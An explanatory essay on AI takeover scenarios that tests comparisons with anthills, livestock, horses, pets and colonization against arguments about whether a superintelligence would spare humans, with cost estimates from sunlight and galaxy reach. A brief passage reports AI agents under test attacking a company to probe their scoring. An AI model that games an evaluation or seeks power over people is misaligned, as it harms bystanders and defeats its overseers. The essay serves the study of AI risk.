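# Where comparisons with ants, animals, pets and colonized peoples fail as guides to how AI would treat humans

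## What are the comparisons with ants, animals, pets and colonies used to argue?

People have often tried to predict how a very powerful artificial intelligence would treat humans from how the strong have treated the weak. They have pointed out that humans pave over anthills, breed and slaughter cattle, dote on dogs and keep rhinos in zoos, and that some human societies have conquered others. Behind all these comparisons is the question of how much an AI with nearly all the power would have to give up to leave humans alive, or to make their lives go well, and whether it would do so.

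In this debate, a superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human, or than all humans together, at nearly every task. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its developers intended, and a takeover occurs when misaligned AI gains effectively all power over the world. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, defines takeover more strictly. Its definition covers only AIs that go egregiously against their developers' intentions and answer to no other human group, and it excludes power gained through deals with humans that the AIs largely honour.

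The comparisons matter most to the question of how AI would treat humans after a takeover. According to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI safety advocates widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to dominate the world, but they disagree more about whether human extinction would follow.

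### Cost and willingness to pay

Sparing humans means leaving them alive with what they need to live. Benefiting them means doing more than that to make their lives go well. An AI could spare humans and do very little else for them. For example, Redwood Research considers an AI that boils the oceans and destroys the biosphere but keeps people alive in a shelter.

Whether an AI would do even that much depends on two quantities. The first, *c*, is the share of its eventual resources that it would give up by keeping humans alive. The second, *w*, is the share it would be willing to give up to spare them, whatever its reason. It might care about people a little, or it might expect another party that cares about them to offer something in return. An AI that acts sensibly on its own preferences leaves humans alive if *w* is greater than *c*.

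The two numbers matter mainly in relation to each other. Redwood Research guesses that *c* is well under one billionth, most of it from a short delay to the AI's industrial growth. If so, a minute *w* could be enough. A much more generous AI could still let everyone die if sparing them required a large enough sacrifice. The inequality also leaves out some dangers. An AI might kill large numbers of people to seize or keep power, or because it actively wanted them dead, and Redwood Research doubts that a very small concern for humans would do much to prevent either.

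Indifference is the case where *w* is zero: the AI has no preference about what happens to humans. A hostile AI would give up resources to harm them, and a slightly concerned AI would have a tiny but positive *w*. Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us*, argues that an indifferent AI would destroy all life that originated on Earth, because it would take the usable energy in the biosphere and the Sun if it had no reason to leave them alone. Redwood Research agrees that humans would die if an AI with all the power had no motive to keep them alive. They disagree about how likely it is that the AI would have no such motive. Soares holds that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the goals its developers want. Redwood Research puts the chance of at least a small motivation to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, and the chance of human extinction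 given a takeover at roughly 25%, in notes that warn how speculative the topic is.

No experiment can yet measure *w* for a superintelligence, which is a large part of why people turn to ants and horses.

### What each comparison is supposed to show

The anthill comparison is usually used to argue that an AI could wipe people out without hating them. A builder whose road runs through an anthill has nothing against ants; the nest is just in the way. The physicist Stephen Hawking used a version with a hydroelectric project, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used one with animals and a highway. A narrower argument uses ants to answer the suggestion that advanced AI might trade with humans and so have no need to kill them. The stock reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) reconstructs the reasoning as being that ants have nothing humans want, and that humans could just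 take it if they did.

Comparisons with wild animals and livestock are used to argue both that AI would spare humans and that it would not. Most of Soares's post is an imagined dialogue, in which an objector points out that people have not killed all the cows. Soares answers that the horse population fell dramatically after the invention of the automobile. The objector replies that there are still plenty of horses because people like them. Soares accepts this, but says it would help humans only if somebody could make an AI like having humans around.

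The hopeful side also argues that people fight to save species that are of little use to them, so an AI might protect humans too. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the wish to preserve nature is a contingent human drive, and that they expect AI to end up with strange desires of its own. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is more hopeful. According to *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'*, a forum post about the dispute, he thinks AI will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals.

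Comparisons with pets and zoo animals describe a future in which humans survive but have no power. Keepers pay for the animals' food, shelter and medicine, sometimes lavishly, but also decide where they live and whether they breed. Some people find this future reassuring, and in a remark attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, being kept as pets is the lucky outcome. Others take the comparison as a warning that an AI could devote substantial resources to humans and still leave them with a life they would never have chosen.

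The comparison with colonized peoples mostly supports pessimism about how AI would treat humans. Colonizers and colonized were the same species, could learn each other's languages, and often traded and signed treaties, yet colonized peoples lost land, self-government and in many places most of their population. The comparison therefore counters the expectation that conversation or trade would keep humans safe. It differs from the anthill comparison because colonizers often wanted the labour of the people they ruled, while a road builder has no use for the labour of ants.

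### The form of the argument

All of these arguments have the same skeleton:

1. Case A has features F and outcome O.
2. Case B also has features F.
3. So case B will have outcome O.

The anthill argument compares AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to ants. Its premise is that in both cases the stronger side has vastly more power and a project that needs the land. Humans destroy the ants in that situation, so the conclusion is that AI would destroy humans. This does not follow with certainty, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) reports that nobody has formulated an acceptable rule for telling valid arguments by analogy from invalid ones.

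Counting similarities is not enough to support an argument from analogy. The encyclopedia borrows an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same color as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but it would be absurd to infer that congruent line segments do too. The argument fails because nothing connects the shared logical properties to the swans' grouping. The philosopher Paul Bartha's account of analogy therefore requires a clear link between the features and the outcome in the original case, and no critical difference that would stop the same link from holding in the new one. A difference that affects whether the conclusion carries over is a disanalogy.

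Some differences between ants and humans don't affect the argument that AI would not trade with humans, just as humans do not trade with ants. For example, ants have six legs and humans have two, but the number of legs does not explain the lack of trade. In AI Impacts' *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace argues that humans don't trade with ants mainly because the two cannot communicate, whereas an AI could communicate with humans. If she is right about the cause, the argument loses its main support, however many other similarities remain.

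Differences between the things compared can also strengthen a conclusion. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The case for life is better for the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though ancient Mars was warmer and so less like Antarctica, because cold makes life less likely.

### Barnett's objection

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who worked on AI forecasting, objected to most analogies used to discuss AI risk in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He argues that people mistake these analogies for arguments, and often intend them as arguments, when they establish almost nothing about how real AIs would behave. In his view, whatever the speaker intended, a vivid comparison leaves the audience with what feels like a specific and credible model of AI, even where no such model exists.

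Barnett's main example came from a podcast interview in which Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher, compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. The animal may be charming, but it is fundamentally alien, and as an adult it could tear off its keeper's face. Barnett asked why she chose a chimpanzee and not a golden retriever. He had no objection to the chimpanzee if she only meant that it was logically possible for an AI to turn out misaligned. But he saw no reason to prefer it to the dog if she meant to show that misalignment was plausible, and he suspected that she left out the dog because it would have undermined her thesis. He made the same complaint about a popular comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to spread their genes but produced creatures with other aims. He thought one could as easily compare AI training to what a person learns within one lifetime.

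Barnett did not want to ban analogies. In a footnote, he distinguished three uses for them: explaining a new concept, evoking a picture, and serving as one example in a class of cases used to estimate how often something happens. He wrote that analogies used in the first two ways are generally bad arguments, even when they explain well. Those used in the third way can support an argument, but only weakly until someone deliberately searches for all the relevant examples, including those that don't fit the preferred image. He wanted detailed arguments about AI itself in place of analogies.

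Most of the comparisons Barnett listed concern whether AI will have bad goals or escape control, and few concern what a victorious AI would do with people. His objection easily extends to that question. Someone who compares humans to ants in an anthill could have compared them to the family dog instead, and that choice determines the conclusion before any evidence about AI is considered. Barnett's distinction between possible and plausible is a little too sharp, though. The encyclopedia recognises a grade in between, where an analogy gives enough reason to take an idea seriously and investigate it, without assigning it a probability. The anthill comparison can reach that grade because it shows that it is ordinary for a powerful species to destroy without malice.

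David Manheim, replying under Barnett's post, questioned whether Barnett had anything better than analogies to offer. The AIs in dispute do not exist yet, so nobody has a tested model of them, and Manheim saw neither a worked-out mechanism nor a concrete prediction in the post. Barnett expected AIs to be born into human society and called this a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim argued that calling an extrapolation straightforward is itself an intuitive judgement, and so amounts to a less direct form of reasoning by analogy. He thought an open analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is, though he granted that analogies can be slippery and would be better if grounded in some concrete predictions.

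The reply is fair but limited. Barnett had called his sketch a picture, not an argument, so its weakness does not make the chimpanzee comparison any stronger, and the charge of selective choice still stands. To address that charge, another commenter, Chris Leong, suggested naming both the comparison you favour and a plausible rival, then explaining where AI falls between them. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) later complained in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's book offered parables and analogies instead of the evidence its title implied. All three work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

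Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, had already tried the systematic search that Barnett's footnote asked for. He collected precedents ranging from asteroid strikes to product recalls and estimated from each how often catastrophe follows. Depending on how he combined them, the starting estimate for human extinction caused by superhuman AI by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One group of precedents was the arrival of a newly capable species, such as humans among the large mammals. For that group, his figures for the share of other species lost ranged from zero to 67%, with a weighted average of 6.69% by one method and 0.524% by another. He observed that the more weight one gives to what humans did to animals, the more worried one should be about AI. A wide search protects against picking only the frightening cases or only the comforting ones. But it cannot show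 whether the causes of the mammoths' extinction would also apply between an AI and people, which Freitas-Groff lists as a reason to doubt the precedent.

Each comparison has to be tested separately, by asking what produced the outcome in the original case, whether that cause is present with AI, and whether any difference makes good treatment of humans more or less likely. Dogs are gentle with people largely because breeders selected for it over many generations, and nobody did the same for chimpanzees. Whether a retriever or a chimpanzee is the better comparison therefore depends on whether training shapes an AI's motives as breeding shaped the dog's. A single difference can also have opposing effects. Humans can talk, plan and build machines, and ants cannot. That gives an AI more reason to bargain with humans than a road builder has to bargain with ants. It also gives the AI a motive to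 remove humans that no road builder has for removing ants, since, as Soares points out, people who have built one superintelligence could build another to compete with it.

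## Would AI treat people as people treat ants?

### The anthill and the highway

Stephen Hawking used an anthill to illustrate the risk from AI in a Reddit question-and-answer session in October 2015. Tegmark (2015) reprinted the exchange in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Hawking advised. A teacher of AI had described "The Terminator Conversation", in which students assume that the danger is an evil machine. The teacher thought the danger was more ordinary, because software has no motives and only optimises, ruthlessly, a function that people wrote. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the matter, and wrote that the real risk was competence, not malice. He wrote that it would be "too bad for the ants" if someone with nothing against them were in charge of a hydroelectric green energy project that would flood their anthill.

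Hawking wrote that people would be in trouble if a superintelligent AI had goals that were not aligned with theirs, and he urged readers not to put humanity in the ants' position. This was a warning, not a prediction that AI would treat people as people treat ants. He had time to weigh the wording, as UPI (2015) reported that he chose words from a computer screen at about 15 a minute and took weeks over his answers.

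Ilya Sutskever said that AI would not actively hate people or want to harm them. He compared its likely treatment of people to how humans treat animals, which they love but don't ask for permission before building a highway. He expected the same relationship, by default, between people and fully autonomous AIs that act on their own behalf. The comparison predates ChatGPT, though it is often taken for a comment on it. Sutskever gave the interviews to the film-maker Tonje Hessen Schei between 2016 and 2019 for the documentary *iHuman*, according to a Guardian description reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. The Guardian released a short film from them in November 2023.

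Hawking's engineer has no feelings about ants and drowns the whole nest, while Sutskever's highway builders are fond of animals but build anyway. A highway kills some animals and cuts through the habitat of others, but it seldom wipes out a species, so Sutskever's remark is mainly about who gets a say. People could have no say and still live comfortably. His analogy suggests a lethal outcome for people only when combined with his claim, in the same film, that solar panels and data centres would quite likely cover the entire surface of the Earth. He did not think AI would inevitably treat people this way. According to *We are nowhere near AGI*, a blog post about a later interview, he has urged companies to build AI that cares about sentient life.

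Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Soares quotes in *But why would the AI kill us*, wrote without mentioning ants that the AI neither hates nor loves you, "but you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Ants die under a road because their nest is in the way, and nobody wants their bodies. In Yudkowsky's version people are the raw material, so they could not save themselves by moving. Ants also appear in arguments about other questions. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, for example, imagines that ants once had a chance to align humans with their interests.

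### The argument in steps

Without the dam and the highway, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI has no malice towards people and no concern for them.
2. It has a goal that it can pursue better with more land, energy or material.
3. People, or things they need to live, are in the way or are part of what it could use.
4. Going round them would cost something, and the AI has no reason to pay.
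5. So the AI goes ahead, and people die.

A biologist in the same session doubted that an AI would want so much. Living things compete for resources because natural selection made them that way, the biologist said, and nobody has to build an AI like that. Hawking agreed that a designed AI could have any goals. But he cited the AI researcher Steve Omohundro for the view that a very intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources whatever its goal, because both would help it achieve that goal.

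Yudkowsky makes a more commercial argument in a later essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. Companies make money from AIs that solve hard problems, and he thinks that training an AI on ever harder problems also trains it to be tenacious. His comparison is the chess program Stockfish, which tries to keep every pawn although it has no emotions about winning. A version that gave up a pawn or two once it was sure to win would not be any simpler to build. Stockfish is good evidence that tenacity needs no emotion, but weaker evidence that an AI would seek unlimited resources, because it has never tried to acquire anything outside the game.

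Current AI systems can already harm a bystander, without malice, while pursuing something else. In August 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported on a July incident in which OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the test's scoring worked. The incident does not show what a superintelligence would want, or whether it would let people die for a small gain, because the agents never faced that choice.

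Ants as a group have survived road building very well. People kill ants mostly where they are a nuisance and have never tried to exterminate them. A road is narrow, and the nests on either side carry on as before. The comparison alone therefore supports the conclusion that an AI would kill the people in its way. To conclude that humans would go extinct, one must also show that everyone would be in the way.

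### Soares's argument from indifference

Soares tries to show this by imagining an AI that is completely indifferent to all sentient life, including humans, and asking what it would do with the Earth.

He begins with the energy in living things, which is why animals eat plants and one another. He recalls that burning a square metre of the biosphere releases about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day, though he warns that he has not done the calculation for years. An AI could use that energy to think faster, finish its designs sooner or fuel its space probes. Because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies permanently out of reach, he argues that a small head start would let the AI reach some extra ones.

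Soares argues that an AI could take the Earth's biosphere as well as the asteroids, as long as the biosphere yields more energy than the AI would use to collect it. This answers a possible objection that the Earth holds very little energy compared with everything else in space, so the AI could mine asteroids and leave people alone. He adds that the AI could kill people without touching their bodies. It would want the Sun's energy and might enclose the Sun in a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure that captures nearly all of its light, and the Earth would then freeze.

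Only a minute share of the Sun's light reaches the Earth, so the AI would lose almost nothing by leaving a gap to let that light through. But if *w* is zero, an indifferent AI would not accept even that small loss.

Christiano, in a reply to Soares's post, calls the energy in the biosphere a rounding error. He thinks the by-products of very fast industrial growth, which could ruin the climate for people, are a more likely and much more important cause of death than the Dyson shell. His version is closer to Hawking's dam than Soares's is, because people die as a side effect of a project that changes the place where they live.

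The argument holds up well if the AI is indifferent, and Soares claims no more than that. When commenters pressed him on whether an AI might care slightly, he answered that the post did not address the question, and he added a note at the top saying so. He does believe that AI is unlikely to care about people, but he argues for that elsewhere. Hawking's anthill example has the same limit. The engineer floods the nest because he doesn't care about ants, but this is not evidence that an AI would be indifferent to people.

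### People could build a rival

Soares also expects an AI to kill people because they could build a rival to it, a danger that ants don't pose to road builders. People would be worse off than ants in this respect, because an AI could have a reason to kill them even if it needed none of their land or energy.

The AI could guard against the danger in other ways, such as watching people closely or building everything so sturdily that a rival could not hurt it. Soares expects killing people to be easier. A monitoring system would have to catch every attempt to build a rival, while the "clever antagonists" behind those attempts worked to subvert the system.

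Christiano thinks the danger would be trivial for a very powerful AI. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could keep the chance of serious trouble from humanity below one in a billion by using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests giving each human several superintelligent police, and reckons that they would use little energy compared with the human's own body. These estimates are guesses, and a wholly indifferent AI would not give up even a trillionth of its resources to spare people. But the estimates do suggest that a slight concern for people would be enough to outweigh the worry about rivals.

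The worry is most serious early on. Christiano grants that a weak AI might struggle to stop people from being a threat without killing them. He thinks war between powerful AIs is even more likely to kill people, because a side that moved a few days faster could end up with far more than its opponents. Soares expects no long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

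The comparison therefore has trouble explaining how people could be both as far behind AI as ants are behind people and a threat worth killing. Hawking told another questioner that machines might one day exceed human intelligence by more than humans exceed snails. People that far behind would be easy to contain. If they were still dangerous enough to be worth killing, the gap would be much smaller than the one between an engineer and an ant, and they would probably also have something to bargain with.

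An AI could also take away the computers and chip factories and leave the people alive. Soares thinks a similar outcome, in which humanity survives within the solar system but never advances beyond a low level of technology, is unlikely. But it would remove most of the danger of a rival without killing anybody, so we can't tell from that danger alone whether people would die.

### An AI would know whom it was harming

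Many ants die because nobody knew they were there. A bulldozer driver doesn't check the ground for nests and couldn't name the species in them. An AI that took over the world would have had to deal with people to do so, and would know a great deal about how they live and what kills them, so it would be very unlikely to destroy humanity by oversight. It could also warn people, whereas a builder can't warn ants.

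Knowing a lot about a creature is not by itself a reason to spare it. Pest controllers learn what ants like to eat so they can put poison in it. An AI that understood people well could similarly deceive them more easily, and would need less effort to remove them.

But exact indifference is less likely towards something one knows well. Christiano suggests that an AI might respond to the facts that humans created it, that it has dealt with them, and that they looked at the time like important actors in the world. He expects real AIs to have messy preferences, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that they would not care at all. He says they might care in either direction. Because so little is at stake for the AI, he argues, even a tiny wish to see people live or die would matter more than anything it gained from their land or energy.

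Soares partly agrees. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but he suspects it would satisfy that preference by building an improved copy, which he does not count as sparing anyone.

### Why people don't trade with ants

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them if they were worth more to it alive. The usual reply is that humans don't trade with ants. Grace (2023) took that reply literally and asked whether ants have anything to offer in trade.

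She found many useful things ants could do for people. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400. Ants could also clean crevices, pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, check inside walls for smoke or rot, carry adhesive to cracks, and dig tunnels for pipes without anyone tearing up the garden. They could also leave people's houses. People can't get most of these services by force, because they can only kill the ants, which leaves the work undone.

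Grace then estimated the price. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, or around $3 worth of sugar if they accept it. She raised this to $5 because foraging ants usually bring home more than they eat. To estimate how much work this would buy, she used a report that a colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip an animal's carcass. If the animal is a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot and the job takes three weeks, the colony moves about 70 grams a day. She guessed that the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh less than a torn-up bread roll, or about 50 grams. A colony could therefore clean the floor for about $5 a day, in a country where light cleaning by a person costs around $35 an hour.

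The estimate is rough. Grace doesn't give the size of the colony that strips the carcass, so it may not match her million ants. The meat ants also work because they get to eat the meat, and a cafeteria would want its floor clean by the next morning. But the estimate would have to be far off for ants to be worthless, particularly for jobs people find difficult, such as cleaning the inside of a pipe.

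Grace thinks the obstacle to trading with ants is communication, since nobody can tell them what the job is or that they will get something in return. She suspects the difficulty goes beyond language, because ants may lack the necessary concepts and perhaps the memory to keep a promise they made five minutes earlier. Still, very little communication would be enough for a deal in which the ants left the kitchen in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden. An AI may have many concepts that people can't follow, but Grace points out that ants wouldn't need to understand all of human thought to make a useful bargain with people either.

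Readers of her essay questioned the honey deal. One doubted ants could reason about the future, and expected them back in the house within a week. Another thought ants clever enough to demand payment for leaving would also be clever enough to be blamed for coming in, and that the householder would treat the demand as extortion. He compared them to migrants who enter a country without permission and offer to leave for $1,000, which few governments would pay even though removing them by force would cost $20,000.

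Being able to talk is also not enough to make a stronger party trade. Slave owners could talk to the people they enslaved, but took their labour by force. Beekeepers profit from honeybees without any bargaining, by taking the honey and leaving cheap syrup in its place. Grace is right that the silence of ants is a poor guide to how an AI would deal with people, who can talk. That removes one obstacle to trade, but the AI would still need a reason to prefer trade to force.

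She also concedes that while ants can do many things humans can't, at some point there will probably no longer be many things humans can do that AI can't. People will then be less useful to AI than ants would be to people if ants could communicate. She does not think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and she expects people to keep some niche uses for a while. Even somebody without skills can be worth paying to move out of the way, but only if the AI would find that cheaper than pushing them aside.

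### Comparative advantage

Some people answer Grace's concession with comparative advantage, an economic result associated with David Ricardo, in which two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. On this view, humans might still have something to sell to an AI that outdid them at every task. Yudkowsky works through an example with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns.

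| | Hours for 10 hot dogs | Hours for 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia is faster at making both hot dogs and buns. On its own, it needs 18 hours to make 30 hot dogs and 8 to make 30 buns, while Sylvania needs 30 and 20. Suppose Sylvania makes only hot dogs. It makes 45 in 45 hours and sends 15 to Freedonia in exchange for 30 buns. Freedonia makes 60 buns in 16 hours and its remaining 15 hot dogs in 9. Each country ends up with 30 hot dogs and 30 buns, and Freedonia has saved one hour and Sylvania five.

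Both countries gain from trade because they give up different numbers of buns to make a hot dog. Freedonia gives up two and a quarter buns in the time it takes to make one, while Sylvania gives up only one and a half. Any exchange rate between those figures leaves both better off, and in the example they trade two buns for a hot dog. This would still be true if Freedonia were a thousand times faster at both jobs, which is why the theory appeals to people who hope to trade with a superintelligence.

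The theory does not guarantee that the weaker party earns enough to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people can have a comparative advantage and still be unable to afford food, because the market price of their labour may be too low. In the example, Sylvania is safe because it keeps its land, flour and ovens whatever Freedonia does, so it can refuse to trade and go back to making its own lunch in 50 hours. A worker who owns nothing has no such fallback, and has to buy food produced with land and electricity that the AI would like to use for something else. Yudkowsky gives the example of a horse, whose work isn't always worth the hay it needs to live on.

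The stronger party may also do better by taking what the weaker one owns than by trading with it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example in which a human needs 10,000 joules of energy to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. Both gain if the human makes one video and sells it to the AI for two hamburgers. The human gets the hamburgers for half the energy needed to make them, and the AI gets the video for 10 joules instead of 20. But the AI could have made 500 videos with the 10,000 joules the human used.

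The AI saves 10 joules by trading and gets 10,000 by taking the energy. On these figures, theft is the better choice unless it uses up more than 99.9% of the energy taken. The size of the AI's lead doesn't affect whether trade is possible, but it greatly affects whether trade is the AI's best option. Countries of roughly equal strength usually lose far more from war than they gain, so textbooks can leave it out. Yudkowsky doesn't think they can leave it out for Europeans and Native Americans, whose labour was not necessarily worth more than the land they lived on.

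In *Comparative Advantage*, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) sees many holes in the textbook argument that this kind of specialisation is the best arrangement for everyone, even in trade among people. He asks in the subtitle whether the advantage belongs to the comparatively powerful. One of his complaints is that, in standard economic theory, a market gives more weight to the welfare of people who own more. It would give almost no weight to a population with nothing left to sell, even if the AI respected every contract.

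People trading with an AI would also face competition from other suppliers. Yudkowsky imagines trying to sell the French billionaire Bernard Arnault an Oreo cookie for $77, which is about the same fraction of Arnault's fortune as the sunlight reaching Earth is of the Sun's output. Even if the cookie would give Arnault $77 worth of pleasure, he won't pay that much if he can buy one in a shop for less. People who hoped to trade work for sunlight would need to do something that the AI couldn't get its own machines to do with fewer resources.

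### Horses and cows

Horses are the usual example of workers who lost out to machines. *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a history of the draft horse. Engines, especially in tractors, reduced the need for draft horses, mainly after the First World War in the United States and after the Second in Europe. Owners sold many of the animals for slaughter, and several breeds declined sharply. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as before, but tractors lowered the price of the work, which had to cover the cost of a horse's feed, stable, vet's bills and the farmer's time.

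How the number of horses fell matters for the comparison. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* defends Yudkowsky's reasoning but leaves unchecked his claim that horses went to glue factories, and treats the exact numbers as unimportant. They are unimportant if the point is only that usefulness can end, but predicting what would happen to people requires knowing why the horse population fell. Owners may have slaughtered their horses, or stopped breeding new ones and let the old ones die. People decide for themselves whether to have children, so a fall in the value of their work would not reduce their numbers the way owners could by breeding fewer foals. People with no other income would instead become poor and then go hungry.

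In *What About The Horses?*, the economist Maxwell Tabarrok (2025) answers critics of his earlier post, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, by arguing that technology is unlikely to do to people what it did to horses. He accepts that it caused mass unemployment and population collapse among horses, even though they must have had a comparative advantage in something. But he points to three differences. Engines could replace horses completely, while AI is an imperfect substitute for people. Better tools make people more productive, but horses can't use tools. And people own the AIs, so they will spend the profits on things that other people make.

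The argument from ownership is strong as long as humans run the economy. Unlike horses, people can own the machines that replace their labor, and a retired person with shares can live well without working. The argument no longer applies after a takeover, when the AIs own themselves and everything else. The ability to use tools also helps people less once they need the AIs' permission to use them. The remaining argument, that AI can't fully replace people, is a prediction about technology that becomes less secure as AI improves.

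Soares expects the replacement to be complete. He argues that a sufficiently capable AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into better trading partners, or into drones that work without payment. He makes a similar argument about cows, which people still keep partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful. Laboratories are trying to grow meat without the animal, and if they succeed, he thinks the number of cows might plummet.

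One commenter under Soares's post doubts that the extremely efficient nanotechnology needed to take people apart for their atoms will ever be possible. The argument about trade doesn't depend on that technology, just as replacing horses with tractors didn't depend on making tractors out of horses. An AI would only need machines that did a person's work with fewer resources than the person needs to live, and it could then run them on the person's share of energy and land. A human body needs only about 100 watts, but a superintelligence could presumably do a great deal with that.

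People might still be able to sell things that are valued because a human made them. Human buyers pay extra for a hand-woven shawl, and an AI that had learned from human culture could end up with similar tastes. But such an AI would not be indifferent to people, because it would be keeping them for something it enjoyed about them, as people do with most of the remaining horses. A commenter on the horse question suggests that people now enjoy riding horses because they worked with them for centuries. If so, affection that began with usefulness can outlast it, though nobody knows whether that would happen in an AI.

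Trade is most promising while AIs still need people. People would then control things an AI wants, such as electricity, factories and permission to operate, and could ask in return for a tiny share of whatever it later acquired. The AI would lose little by agreeing, and ants have never been able to make such an offer. But the AI would have to hand over that share after it had stopped needing anything from people, when nobody could force it to. The people making the deal would also have to judge whether the AI's promise was honest without understanding its mind well.

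## How does the cost of sparing people compare with the cost of sparing animals?

### People and wild animals need the same land

People harm wild animals mostly by growing food. According to Our World in Data's *Half of the world's habitable land is used for agriculture* (2024), food production is the biggest cause of biodiversity loss, and farming takes up 44% of the world's land outside glaciers, deserts and other barren ground. That is 48 million square kilometres, about five times the area of the United States, up from about 4 million a thousand years ago.

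The warm, wet, fertile land that suits crops and cattle also suits most wild animals, so they can't easily go elsewhere. The world has about 0.6 hectares of farmland per person, a little less than a football pitch. A single elephant ranges over far more land.

People could manage with less land. Livestock take up 80% of farmland, counting the fields that grow their feed, but meat, dairy and farmed fish supply only 17% of the world's calories and 38% of its protein. Our World in Data argues that eating more plants and giving up biofuels would free large areas. Much of what people would give up for wildlife is therefore food they prefer rather than food they need to survive. The sacrifice would still be large, because billions of people would have to change what they eat, and some herders live on grassland too dry for crops.

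Several estimates suggest that an AI could make room for all of humanity by giving up a billionth of its resources or less. If people gave up a billionth of the world's farmland for wild animals, the animals would get about five hectares, a small field that could not hold them all.

### How much sunlight people need

The Sun shines in every direction, and hardly any of its light hits the Earth. By the time the light has travelled as far as the Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd², where d is the distance from the Sun. The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is the Earth's radius. Its share of the sunlight is therefore

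πR² / 4πd² = R² / 4d².

The Earth's radius is about 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun is about 150 billion metres, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's energy, or one part in 2.2 billion. An AI that enclosed the Sun in a Dyson shell would lose that share by leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth.

Human bodies need much less energy than that. Yudkowsky notes that a body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion of them need 800 gigawatts. Toby Ord's *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021) puts the sunlight reaching the Earth at about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts and the Sun's whole output at about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Eight billion bodies therefore use about four millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. People also need food, clean water and warmth, which take more energy to provide than this figure includes. But even if an AI used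 a thousand times as much energy on each person as the body uses, the total would be about two trillionths of the Sun's output.

The energy an AI could get by burning every living thing is also small by this measure. If Soares's rough figure of ten days' sunlight per square metre held for the whole planet, including the oceans, the biosphere would yield as much energy as the Sun gives off in about 0.4 milliseconds. An AI might want that energy before it had built anything in space, but the amount would be negligible once it had a Dyson shell.

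### The cost of delay

An AI that planned to spread beyond the solar system would probably lose more by starting late, and so reaching fewer galaxies, than by leaving people some sunlight. Ord calculates that something leaving now at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away, a region containing about 20 billion galaxies. The region's radius shrinks by about one light year each year, after factoring out the expansion of the universe. Ord puts the resulting loss at about one part in 5 billion of the region's volume, or three galaxies, a year.

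Keeping people alive could slow an AI down, because the fastest way to build would probably make the Earth uninhabitable. Machines turn the energy they use into heat, so if an AI's factories used far more power than the Earth receives from the Sun, they could boil the oceans. Ryan Greenblatt mentions this as a possible cause of death in his notes for Redwood Research. To avoid killing people, the AI could build more slowly on the Earth, put people in shelters before it expanded, or move its heavy industry into space sooner than it otherwise would.

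The costs in the table follow from Ord's figures. "Everything within reach" means the energy of all the stars that something travelling at the speed of light could reach if it left today.

| What the AI gives up | Share of the Sun's output | Share of everything within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Power for eight billion human bodies | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁰ |
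| The whole Sun | 1 | 10⁻²⁰ |
| One day's delay | – | 5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| One month's delay | – | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One year's delay | – | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The AI would lose more than a billion times as much from a month's delay as from giving people the whole Sun. The cost of sparing people, *c*, therefore depends almost entirely on how long they would delay the AI.

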